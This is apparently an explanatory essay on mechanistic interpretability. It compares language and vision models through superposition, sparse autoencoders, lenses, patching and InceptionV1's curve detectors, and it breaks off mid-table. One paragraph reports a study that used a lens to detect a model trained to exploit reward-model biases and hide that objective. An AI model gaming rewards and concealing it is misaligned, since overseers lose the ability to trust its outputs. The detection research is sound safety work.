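# Do vision models refute the claim that language models are uniquely interpretable?

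## What it means to interpret a neural network

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, which an automatic training process adjusts until the program does its task well. Nobody writes the rules it ends up following, so interpretability research tries to recover them. Mechanistic interpretability, the most ambitious branch of this research, aims to turn the learned computation into algorithms and concepts that a person can follow. Bereska and Gavves (2024) call this reverse engineering in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*.

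Some researchers hold that language models are easier to interpret than other networks because language already divides the world into human concepts. The strong form of the claim is that only language models can feasibly be interpreted. The field's history seems to count against this, since the first detailed accounts of neurons and their connections came from image models, and the field moved to text later. Whether those accounts refute the claim depends on what researchers understood in each case, and describing that requires some terminology.

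### Neurons, activations and weights

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. For a given input, each neuron outputs one number, called its activation. To compute it, the neuron multiplies each activation in the layer below by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and usually applies a fixed nonlinear function. The most important such function here is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Neuron A excites neuron B if the weight from A to B is positive and inhibits B if it is negative. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for all inputs, while the activations change with the input.

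A layer of 512 neurons turns each input into 512 activations, which can be pictured as a point in a 512-dimensional space. Each neuron is one axis of that space, and each weighted mixture of neurons is a direction in it.

### Four kinds of model

InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet), Google's 2014 image classifier, takes in the pixels of a photograph and outputs a score for each of the thousand categories in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. It is trained to give the correct label a high score. It is a convolutional network, which means that each unit takes input from only a small window of the layer below, and the network applies the same weights across the whole picture. A wheel in the left corner therefore activates the same detector as a wheel in the right corner. "Neuron" conventionally means this detector across all positions, also called a channel, rather than its copy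 at one position. The weights between two neurons form a small grid, such as five by five, with one weight for each relative position, so a person can view the connection as a small image.

A transformer language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and is trained to predict the next token. The model turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Every layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions in the text, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately. Both add their results to a running vector for that position, called the residual stream. The smallest version that is still hard to analyze has one layer. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer model with 512 MLP neurons, trained on 100 billion tokens.

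It makes sense to ask what a single neuron means only in some parts of a transformer. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains why. One could apply a linear transformation to the residual stream and undo it in the weights that follow, and the model would compute the same thing with different axes, so there is no reason to expect any one axis to stand for something. Inside the MLP, the nonlinear function acts on each axis separately, so changing the axes this way would generally change what the model computes. This makes features more likely to line up with neurons, though they need not. The same holds for a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens.

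CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of two networks that each output a vector. One encodes images and may be either a convolutional network or a vision transformer; the other is a transformer that encodes text. Training takes a batch of pictures with their captions and pushes each picture's vector towards the vector for its own caption and away from those for all the other captions in the batch. The captions, rather than a fixed list of categories, determine what counts as a good output from the image encoder, even though it never receives text as input.

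A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images as input. An image encoder, often CLIP's, converts the image into vectors, and a small connecting network usually converts these into the format the language model takes. The resulting visual tokens are placed in the same sequence as the word tokens. The model is still trained to predict text, but with the image as part of its input.

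### Features, circuits and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, in one neuron or in a combination of neurons. For example, InceptionV1 has neurons that detect curves at particular angles.

Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions of a feature. If any function of the input counts, then "cat plus car" is a feature, which seems wrong. If a feature must be something humans understand, the definition excludes, for example, a chemical structure that a protein-folding model has detected but chemists have not. They tentatively adopt a third definition, that a feature is a property to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron. The choice matters for the dispute over language because requiring human understanding makes features understandable by definition, in both text and images.

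Most work also assumes that a feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, and that when several features are present, their directions add, each scaled by its strength. This is a good approximation, but it does not always hold. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points to interpretable features with a more complicated geometry than a single direction. Bereska and Gavves describe language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle and use the circle for calendar arithmetic.

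A circuit is a set of features and the weights between them that together carry out a computation. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a clear example in a middle layer of InceptionV1, where a neuron detects cars. Its incoming weights make it respond to windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, the model spreads the car signal over several neurons that mainly detect other things, especially dogs, even though one would expect that layer to contain a better car detector.

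Neurons that respond to several unrelated things are polysemantic. One in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and Bricken and colleagues found one in their small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons make circuits hard to read. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, one weight stands for 25 possible connections. Both vision and language models have polysemantic neurons, but Elhage and colleagues thought in 2022 that neurons with a single meaning were particularly rare in large language models. The early evidence from individual neurons therefore did not suggest that language models were easier to interpret than vision models.

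The car signal illustrates superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by representing them with overlapping combinations of neurons. Suppose a network must represent three features (car, dog and boat) with two neurons, A and B, whose activations can be negative because they apply no ReLU. The network can give each feature a direction in the plane, with the three directions 120 degrees apart: car is (1, 0), dog is (−0.5, 0.87) and boat is (−0.5, −0.87). To read a feature back, the next layer multiplies the two activations by that feature's direction, adds the products and applies a ReLU.

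| Present in the input | Neuron A | Neuron B | Car, dog, boat before ReLU | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| car | 1 | 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| dog | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| boat | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5, −0.5, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| car and dog | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| all three | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one of the three features is present, the next layer recovers it perfectly, because the interference with the other two is negative and the ReLU sets it to zero. When two are present, each is recovered at half strength. When all three are present, their directions cancel and none can be recovered. An activation of −0.5 in neuron A could mean a dog or a boat, and distinguishing them requires the activations of both neurons.

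The trick is useful when features are sparse, meaning rarely active. If each of the three features is present in 5% of inputs, independently of the others, only about one in twenty of the inputs that contain any feature contain more than one. That share rises to more than half if each feature is present in half of inputs, and errors become common.

Elhage and colleagues showed that ordinary training produces such arrangements. They trained a tiny network to compress five features of differing importance into two dimensions and reconstruct them. When the features were always active, the network stored only the two most important, each in its own dimension. At 80% sparsity (each feature absent four times in five), it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. Without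 the ReLU, it never stored more than two. Real layers have many more dimensions and therefore far more room for this. An n-dimensional space holds only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. However, these are toy networks trained on artificial data, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much carries over to real networks.

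A neuron can also be polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues imagine a model with a single neuron that either fires or doesn't, and four equally common features, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model predicts that feature's token perfectly and otherwise splits its probability evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for two features, the model always splits its probability evenly between two tokens, so the polysemantic neuron gives a lower loss of ln 2, about 0.7. Their argument concerns cross-entropy, the standard loss for predicting tokens, but image classifiers normally train on cross-entropy too, so it gives no obvious reason to expect either vision or language models to have fewer polysemantic neurons.

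### Reading what a neuron responds to

The simplest way to find out what a neuron represents is to run a large dataset through the model and look at the inputs that activate the neuron most. This works for both images and text, and for any direction in activation space as well as single neurons. Its weakness is that different things occur together in real data. If most photographs of dogs contain grass, we may not be able to tell from the top examples alone whether the neuron detects dogs or grass.

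Feature visualization shows more directly what causes a neuron to fire. Researchers start with an image of random noise, calculate how a small change to each pixel would alter the neuron's activation, adjust all the pixels in the direction that raises it, and repeat. Whatever appears in the final image is there because it made the neuron fire more. In practice, the basic version produces images full of fine-grained static that strongly activate the neuron but resemble nothing. *Feature Visualization* (2017) surveys the remedies, such as penalising high-frequency noise or requiring that the image still activate the neuron after small random shifts and rotations. The method only works if inputs can be changed slightly. A pixel can be made a little brighter, but a word can't be made slightly more like another word, so people who study language models rely much more on top-activating passages.

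Researchers can use optimized images to catch errors in interpreting dataset examples, and vice versa. An image optimized to activate one InceptionV1 neuron had eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggested that the neuron detected the top of a dog's head. When the researchers optimized several images at once and rewarded differences between them, some had no eyes, but all had fur. The dataset examples were also consistent with a fur detector, and they included a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

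Two further tools read or alter activations during a run. The logit lens applies a language model's final layer to an intermediate activation to produce scores over the output vocabulary, as if the model stopped at that point. Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another to see whether the output changes. This tests whether the model uses the information in the activation or merely contains it.

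### Sparse autoencoders

If features are overlapping directions, looking at neurons one by one will not find them. Since 2023, most researchers have used the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned list. *Position* (2025) traces the underlying idea to earlier work that trained such networks directly on images rather than text and recovered features such as edges.

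Take an activation vector x. In the form that *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses for language models, with a ReLU as the nonlinearity, an encoder computes a strength for every feature on the list, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from those strengths:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec}$$

The vector f is much longer than x. Bricken and colleagues tried lists of between 512 and 131,072 features for their 512 neurons and concentrated on one of 4,096. Each row of the encoder matrix W_enc tests for one feature, and the bias b_enc sets how strong the evidence has to be before the feature registers. Each column of the decoder matrix W_dec is a feature's direction in activation space, and b_dec is a constant starting point to which the active features add. Training minimises a loss with two terms,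 here in the notation of *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026):

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

The squared difference between x and its reconstruction penalises lost information. The other term penalises the sum of the feature strengths, which pushes most of them to zero. λ sets the relative weight of the two terms.

The car, dog and boat example shows why both terms are necessary. Suppose that the SAE has found the right three directions and receives the activation (−0.5, 0.87). The answer "dog, strength 1" reconstructs it exactly, but so does "car 1, dog 2, boat 1", because equal amounts of all three cancel out. Only the sparsity term favors the first answer, whose strengths total 1 rather than 4. The decoder's directions must have a fixed length, because otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty by shrinking every strength and stretching every direction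 to match. A common variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the K largest strengths.

An SAE's features come without labels, so someone has to work out what each one means by reading the inputs that activate it most, or by changing its strength and watching the output, as *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) describes. An SAE also reconstructs the model's activations imperfectly, and *RAVEL* (2024) notes that the larger the error, the less faithful the analysis is to the model. There is no agreed measure of success. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number that would show whether an SAE was working and found none that satisfied them.

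### What "tractable" can mean

The strong form of the language claim depends on what "tractable" means, and people use the word in at least three senses. The later sections identify which of these senses each result is relevant to.

Interpreting a neural network can mean saying what its neurons or features represent and checking that those descriptions are right. Checking is the harder part. Bricken and colleagues want a description of when a feature is active to hold on varied inputs, including ones designed to disprove it, and to fit the feature's effect on later layers. A label written after a glance at the ten inputs that activate a feature most strongly falls well short of that standard.

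Interpreting a network can also mean tracing through its weights how some features produce others. As a test, Olah and colleagues propose that someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. Understanding each feature doesn't guarantee this, because features that share neurons also share weights, and some of the apparent connections between them are by-products of the sharing. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) describes these spurious connections as a central obstacle to moving from explaining one output on one input to explaining how the model works in general.

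Finally, it can mean that people could do the work in a feasible amount of time. When the online journal Distill opened its series on circuits in 2020, it described InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons as few enough for a group of people to work through, and Olah and colleagues report spending thousands of hours on individual neurons. At a minute per feature, one person would need more than 2,000 hours to go through the largest SAE that Bricken and colleagues trained, which covered a single small layer. But the amount of work depends on the tools available. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports that finding the features requires only unlabelled activations and orders of magnitude less computing than training the model did, and it scores them with automated interpretation instead of human readers. New tools can therefore make one kind of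 model tractable in this sense, or leave it behind other kinds, without any change in the model itself.

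## The case that language models are specially easy to interpret

Joseph, who researches vision models, gives the clearest statement of the claim that language models are specially easy to interpret. Her post *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems* (Joseph, 2024) announced Prisma, a software library for studying the internals of vision transformers. In the comments, as soniajoseph_, she argued that language is "already optimized by humans to modularize reality into this nice clean way". Perception that has passed through language is therefore "by definition human interpretable", which gives people who study language models a head start.

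She complained that interpretability researchers tend to treat images and other data as an extension of language, when language may be the special case. She did not conclude that people should stick to language models. Future systems may take in data that people have no words for, much as bees see ultraviolet light and turtles navigate by magnetic fields, and researchers would then need methods that don't depend on words. She called all of this intuition she had yet to formalize.

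*From Tokens to Spaces*, an essay on a personal website, makes a similar comparison. It says that in language the tokens largely determine what a feature means, while the concepts in sparse autoencoders trained on vision models are "far less straightforward" to interpret. Both texts compare difficulty, and neither claims that only language models are tractable. *Prisma*, a later paper by Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), attributes the slower progress on vision to a more mundane obstacle, the lack of accessible software and pre-trained weights.

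The language claim rests on four arguments, which can succeed or fail separately.

### Human concepts in the training text

A sentence about a fruit bowl divides the scene into fruit, bowl and table in a way that a photograph doesn't, because the writer has already chosen what to mention and which words to use. A model that predicts text well has to track many of the distinctions those words mark. Specialists add terms where ordinary vocabulary runs out. Joseph mentions wine tasters, who talk about "bouquet" and "mouth-feel", and make-up artists, who have terms for effects that most people can't see. So a great deal of what people perceive has a name somewhere in the training text.

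If learning from language makes a model easier to interpret, it should do so for image models too. Joseph expects CLIP, which learned from captions, to have a more interpretable representation of the world than DINO, which learned from images without labels or captions. She also mentions the idea that CLIP is more interpretable than a vision transformer trained only on ImageNet categories, but calls it an unproven intuition and lists it as an open problem.

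The weak step in this argument is "by definition". A model can take in and produce human concepts while doing something unfamiliar in between. For example, the neuron that responds to both HTTP requests and Korean text is in a model trained only on text.

The commenter Joseph was answering went further and suspected that the apparent transparency of language holds research back. Researchers usually pick a concept they can already name, such as the indirect object of a sentence, and look for the part of the model that computes it. They don't look for "frobnoloids", the commenter's made-up word for a category that helps predict text but that people have never named. If language models use many such categories, researchers can often succeed on named concepts and still know little about the rest of the model.

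The same commenter thought that image models have their own advantages. An image generator is much smaller than a language model of comparable ability, so there is less to interpret. And for a network that compresses and reconstructs images, the correct output is known exactly because it is the input image, whereas nobody knows the ideal probabilities for the next word of an essay. These points make it hard to settle the matter by considering only the training data, though they don't show that image models are easier to interpret overall.

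### A word for every activation

A language model's last step turns a vector into a score for each token in its vocabulary, and the logit lens applies that step to vectors from earlier layers. Normally the model takes the residual stream at the final layer, normalizes it (rescales it to a standard size) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, W_U, which contains a direction for each token. This produces the scores, called logits, which the softmax function converts into probabilities.

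Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, trace the logit lens to a 2020 post by a writer called nostalgebraist, who tried it on OpenAI's GPT-2. One runs the model on a text, picks a position and an intermediate layer, and records the residual stream there, h_ℓ. Then one skips all the remaining layers and computes

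$$\text{logits} = W_U \, \mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)$$

and sorts the tokens by score. The top few are the reading.

In a simplified example that ignores the normalization, the vocabulary contains only "spider", with direction (1, 0), and "eight", with direction (0, 1). The model is completing a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. Halfway through the layers, the residual stream is (2, 0.5), so "spider" scores 2 and "eight" scores 0.5, which softmax converts to 82% and 18%. At the final layer, the residual stream is (0.5, 3), and "eight" gets 92%. From these two results, a reader would guess that the model first identified the animal.

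This makes sense because each layer adds its output to the residual stream instead of replacing it. The vector at a middle layer has the same number of dimensions as the final one, and one can think of the layers as refining a guess about the next token. Rai and colleagues note that people also apply the lens to the output of a single attention block or MLP, before the model adds it to the stream, to see which words that component promotes.

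An image classifier has a final step too, but its list of outputs is much more limited. Joseph fed each patch of an image through the final step of a vision transformer, which scores ImageNet's thousand categories. In a photograph of a cat sitting in a toilet, this method labelled the cat patches as cat and the toilet patches as toilet, although the model had only learned to give one label to the whole picture. But it also labelled the middle of a green apple as a bagel. A yellow patch on a goldfinch could mean "yellow", "wing", "goldfinch", "bird" or "animal", and ImageNet's categories don't cover all of these. In Joseph's words, vision has "no canonical dictionary matrix".

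The vocabulary guarantees a reading for any vector, but the reading may be wrong. The multiplication produces a ranked list of words even for a vector that has nothing to do with words. The logit lens also relies on a direction meaning the same thing in every layer, which is roughly true near the output but often false near the input. A logit lens reading is therefore a hypothesis that must be tested with an intervention.

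### Experiments that change one word

Activation patching is such an intervention, and it works best with two inputs that differ in exactly one respect. These pairs are easy to write in text. For example, "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". If we change the second "John" to "Mary", it should continue with "John". The two sentences have the same grammar and, if each name is one token, the same length, so every position in one has a counterpart in the other.

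The component to patch is usually an attention head. Each attention block contains several heads, which work in parallel, and each has its own pattern of which earlier positions to take information from. We run the model on both sentences and save every head's output. Then we run the changed sentence again, but overwrite one head's output with the one saved from the original sentence, and see how far the answer moves back towards "Mary". With invented numbers:

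| Run | Score for "Mary" | Score for "John" | Difference | Effect restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original sentence | 15.0 | 11.5 | 3.5 | 100% |
| changed sentence | 11.4 | 14.9 | −3.5 | 0% |
| changed sentence, head A from original | 13.6 | 12.9 | 0.7 | 60% |
| changed sentence, head B from original | 11.5 | 14.8 | −3.3 | 3% |

A difference of 3.5 means that the model gives "Mary" about 33 times the probability of "John". Changing one word moves the difference by 7. Restoring head A's output moves it back by 4.2, or 60% of the way, so head A carries information about which name occurred twice, and the rest of the model uses it. Head B hardly matters. If we had compared the original with an unrelated sentence, head A might have mattered because of the topic, the length or the word order, and we couldn't have told which.

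*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) used a refined form of this method to study the task in GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads. The researchers found a circuit of 26 heads in seven groups. Some heads detect that a name has appeared before. Others use this to steer the last group away from the repeated name, and the last group copies the remaining name to the output. When the researchers replaced everything outside the circuit with its average output on similar sentences, the circuit still produced 87% of the model's preference for the right name.

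The circuit also had parts that nobody would have designed. Some heads make the correct answer less likely, and when the researchers disabled the main copying heads, backup heads took over. Wang and colleagues reported that their own tests showed gaps in the explanation, which covers one kind of sentence in one small model. The circuit is also a circuit in a looser sense than the car detector in InceptionV1. Rai and colleagues point out that work on language models stretched the term to include connections between whole components, such as attention heads. It is useful to know which heads pass on the repeated name, but we would still need to find out which features they read and how their weights pick those features out.

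Well-matched pairs of inputs are easy to produce in text, but it is much harder to make such a minimal change to a photograph. Turning a dog into a cat alters fur, outline and face at once, and blurring the dog or covering it with noise produces a picture unlike anything in the training data. In *Foundations in Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability*, an abstract for a talk, Rudman attributes the scarcity of work on multimodal models to the lack of good ways to corrupt images for causal analysis. But the talk also presents a new corruption scheme, so the difficulty may reflect a lack of methods more than a permanent property of images. Patching does work on vision models. Joseph found one attention head in a vision transformer where a patch switched the prediction from tabby cat to Border collie.

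### Models that describe their own activations

A language model can also help interpret activations. Researchers can insert an activation into a prompt and ask the model what it means, or train a model to answer questions about activations. A third method is to train a system to turn an activation into a written description and then reconstruct the activation from the description alone. This provides a check on the description, because the reconstruction will be inaccurate if the description leaves out too much.

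Such methods can express relations between concepts, which a ranked list of single words can't, but a fluent description may be wrong. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study from Claude's developer, Anthropic, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) warn that these methods take considerably more computation than lens methods and may produce descriptions with no basis in the activations.

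They also tested whether a model's reports depend on its internal state. They told Claude that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, and asked what it noticed. While the model was reading the question, they added a direction associated with a word such as "lightning". In most trials the model reported the right concept. In the lightning example, it didn't mention lightning before the point in its answer where the report was due, so the added direction wasn't simply making the model say the word at every opportunity.

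InceptionV1 can't do this because it only outputs scores for a thousand categories. But researchers could train a separate language model to describe an image model's activations. Language models would then have only the advantage that their activations already feed into a system that produces words.

### Tracing circuits in larger models

The GPT-2 study required a hand-picked task and a lot of manual work. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) tried to do something similar for almost any prompt, in terms of features. The researchers trained transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders but predict an MLP's output from its input instead of reconstructing the activation they receive. A transcoder makes this prediction using a few features, so it can stand in for the MLP. The researchers then hold the model's attention patterns fixed for a given prompt,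 which makes each feature's direct effect on later features linear and lets them graph which features led to the answer.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using 30 million features. When asked to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas and then features that promote the answer "Austin". Replacing the Texas features with California features changed the answer to "Sacramento", so the model had computed the state as a separate step.

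They also reported that the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Because the method holds attention patterns fixed, its graphs can't explain why the model attended to one word and not another. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) also note that training the features takes a lot of compute.

Circuit tracing shows that people can partly follow what a large language model does, but it does not show that language made this possible. To show that, a comparable attempt on images would have to fail. A vision transformer also has MLPs and attention blocks, so researchers could in principle train transcoders on one and draw the same kind of graph.

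### Representations that the model could put into words

The Jacobian lens of Gurnee and colleagues depends on language much more directly. It corrects the logit lens's assumption that directions mean the same thing in all layers. Take the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t, nudge it slightly, and see how the final layer changes at that position and at later ones. The Jacobian is the matrix that records these changes. Averaging it over positions and a thousand samples of text gives one matrix per layer:

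$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Here t′ is any position from t onwards. An activation may lead to a word in one text for reasons specific to that text. Averaging removes these effects and leaves the activation's general tendency to make the model output the word, at the current position or a later one. If J_ℓ left every vector unchanged, the Jacobian lens would be identical to the logit lens. The two agree closely in the last several layers, but in earlier layers the Jacobian lens gives sensible words where the logit lens doesn't.

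Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and "spider" appeared in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. To test whether the model was using it, they measured how much of the "spider" direction and of the "ant" direction the activation contained, and swapped the two amounts. For example, an activation with 3 units of spider and 0.2 of ant would then have 0.2 of spider and 3 of ant, with everything else the same. After the swap, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

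On 50 prompts of this kind, with replacement concepts chosen at random from the same category, the exchange produced the matching answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Exchanging the intermediate concepts took effect about 17 percent earlier in the model's depth than exchanging the answers did. This suggests that the model determines the animal first, and that the exchange doesn't swap the answers directly through some "eight" already contained in the "spider" direction.

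A broader test gave weaker results. The researchers took countries, months, animals and number words, and checked whether one exchange would work across different questions about the same thing, such as a country's capital, language and continent. It worked in 76 of 192 trials, or 40%, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and badly for number words. Either the model handles small numbers some other way, or its directions for them don't match those of the corresponding words.

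The lens can read only a small part of the model. At any point about 25 word directions are active above chance level, and they account for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations. In roughly the first third of the layers, the readings are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether those layers contain nothing that can be put into words or the lens fails to find it. The lens also names only concepts that fit into a single token, and it doesn't show how they relate to one another, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" appear as separate items on a list.

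But that small readable part has a large effect on reasoning. In another experiment, the researchers found a direction for each hidden intermediate concept without using the lens, then split each direction into a part made up of word directions and a remainder. The word part accounted for only about 10 to 15% of the variation, yet swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28% of trials, and in 6% when the researchers prevented the remainder from acting through the word directions.

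Many other abilities don't depend on the readable part. After the researchers removed the ten strongest word directions at each position across a wide band of layers, the model could hardly answer two-step questions, but it did about as well as before on multiple-choice questions, judging sentiment and finding answers in a passage. In another experiment, the model continued a text with line breaks at about the right width, which requires tracking the number of characters in each line, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and changing them changed the answer. The model has the count in both cases but puts it into a readable form only when asked for it.

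This supports a narrower claim than Joseph's. Language models seem to have a part that people can read in words, and the model uses it for multi-step reasoning. But fluent writing relies mostly on the rest of the model, which words do little to explain. Text input may also not be what makes the readable part readable, since the lens produces sensible readings when Claude looks at a picture of a face or reads a raw protein sequence. The main reason may be the model's output vocabulary.

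The lens may be able to find things nobody put in the prompt. Gurnee and colleagues applied it to a model that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in the systems that score its answers, and to conceal this. When the model began answering ordinary questions such as "What is 17 times 23?", the lens found the words "reward" and "bias". It never found them in a comparison model without the hidden objective, and the logit lens found neither word. But Gurnee and colleagues knew the hidden objective and could look for words connected with it. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's models, though Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

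### What one counterexample can settle

The strong form of the language claim is that no network other than a language model is tractable. A single well-understood image model would refute it, however unusual that model was, but would not refute the claim that language models are easier to interpret on average. Suppose that people could understand nine out of ten language models but only one out of ten image models. That one image model would refute the strong form, but the comparative claim would still be true. Finding a hundred circuits inside that image model wouldn't refute the comparative claim either, since they would all come from one network. To test the comparative claim, researchers have to apply the same methods and standards to a range of language models and image models.

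The strong form also has to be tested by the same standard for language and image models. If "tractable" means that people can explain most of what goes on in a network, language models don't currently qualify, so the strong form would fail even without a counterexample, because it takes them to be tractable. Another commenter under Joseph's post thought in 2024 that mechanistic interpretability had not yet done anything really useful in any domain. If "tractable" means that people can correctly describe some features and trace how the model computes them, language models do qualify, and it is fair to ask only as much of an image model.

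A defender could also reply that an image model got its readable concepts from language. This objection is serious for CLIP, which learned from captions. It partly applies to InceptionV1 too, because people chose and named its thousand categories. It would apply least to a feature that no caption or category mentions but that people can still describe precisely and trace through the weights.

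## Curve and high-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1

The early layers of InceptionV1 contain two families of neurons that would be hard to attribute to language. One detects curves, and the other detects places where fine detail gives way to a smooth or blurred area. Neither curves nor these transitions are among ImageNet's thousand categories, and the network never received any text.

Both families became known through the Circuits thread, a series in which Distill invited researchers to study InceptionV1 neuron by neuron. Distill called the work early-stage exploratory research and asked for critical comments to appear alongside it. The researchers began with the first five layers (conv2d0, conv2d1, conv2d2, mixed3a and mixed3b) because circuits there are only a few steps from the pixels. They sorted the 1,056 neurons in these layers into families, spending months on a few and only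 minutes on many others.

### What makes a curve neuron fire

Olah and colleagues call ten neurons in layer mixed3b curve detectors. They report that each responds to curved lines and boundaries at one orientation, with a radius of around 60 pixels. They give seven arguments that these neurons detect curves and not something that tends to appear alongside curves. Four concern the neurons' responses, and three concern the weights.

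Feature visualization is the simplest method. Optimizing an image to excite any of the ten neurons produces a curve, even when the procedure also rewards differences between the images. If a neuron responded equally to curves and clock faces, some of the images should contain clock faces. But this only shows what excites the neuron most, so the neuron could still respond weakly to something else.

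To check for that, the researchers looked at one of the ten, neuron 379, across its whole range of activations on ImageNet. Its average value before the ReLU was about −200, and it fired in 11% of cases. The crops that activated it most strongly contained clean curves at its preferred orientation, and weaker activations came from curves that were too flat or slightly rotated. The most negative values came from curves more than 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation.

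Without seeing the activations, one of the researchers then labelled more than 800 crops as a curve, an imperfect curve, an opposing curve or unrelated. His labels matched the activations well for crops that activated the neuron strongly, but he had labelled many of the crops that activated it more weakly as unrelated. To find out why the neuron fired for these crops, the researchers multiplied each activation in the layer below by its weight to neuron 379 and visualized the result. In many of the crops, this revealed a faint curve that he had missed.

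Strong activations are very rare, so the researchers also weighted each activation by its size, so that an activation of 500 in one crop out of 10,000 counts as much as an activation of 5 in one crop out of 100. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the neuron's total output. The researchers explain the other 45% as the result of labelling errors and noisy images that make the neuron misfire. The faint curves support this explanation, but 45% is a lot to attribute to error, and it is the weakest number in their case.

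The researchers drew curves of known radius and orientation, because photographs come without measurements of the curves in them. Some of these drawings raised a neuron's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on ImageNet. Changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference. The neurons responded to a wide range of radii but only a narrow range of orientations. They responded weakly to straight edges at the preferred orientation, which one can think of as curves with an infinite radius. They also responded to a sharp corner if one of its arms lay along the preferred curve, and the response grew stronger as the researchers rounded the corner.

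These drawings also showed that barely visible changes in radius or orientation sometimes moved an activation by several standard deviations. "Detects curves at this angle" therefore describes a neuron's general behaviour well but is not enough to predict its exact activation on a particular image.

In the fourth test, the researchers took photographs that activated one curve detector and rotated them. The neuron's activation rose and fell smoothly around its preferred angle, and as it fell, the detector for the next orientation became more active. Ten evenly spaced detectors would be 36 degrees apart, but the actual spacing is less regular and leaves two large gaps, which the researchers thought a separate group of "double curve" neurons helped to fill.

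For unknown reasons, the neurons respond slightly more when short lines stick out from the curve at right angles, like the teeth of a comb. The researchers suggested wheel spokes, fur or a shortcut in the circuit as possible causes, but did not favour any of them. Curve detectors in a network trained on pictures of places show the same effect.

### How the weights build a curve detector

The network builds its curve detectors in stages. The first layer consists mostly of colour detectors and small edge filters called Gabor filters, which come in pairs that are negatives of each other. Suppose one filter subtracts the brightness on the left from the brightness on the right, and its partner does the reverse. For an edge with brightness 0.2 on the left and 0.8 on the right, the first outputs 0.6 and the second outputs −0.6, which the ReLU turns into 0. A neuron in the next layer that adds the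 two gets 0.6, and it gets the same result if the dark and light sides are swapped. It therefore detects the edge regardless of which side is darker, and later neurons that use its output inherit this tolerance.

The next stages join edges into lines and small curves, and then join those into larger curves. A toy example shows how the last step can work. Take a detector for an arch, like the top of a circle. It receives input from three places, left, middle and right, and each place has one detector for rising lines, one for level lines and one for falling lines. To keep the example small, it ignores how high up each line is. The weights are:

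| Place | Rising line | Level line | Falling line |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| middle | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| right | −1 | 0 | +1 |

An arch rises on the left, is level in the middle and falls on the right, so the positive weights follow its tangent, the direction of the curve at each place. The negative weights are for lines that belong to a curve facing the other way. With a bias of −0.5, the detector responds as follows:

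| Picture | Lines at left, middle and right | Sum, including bias | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| arch | rising, level, falling | 1 + 1 + 1 − 0.5 = 2.5 | 2.5 |
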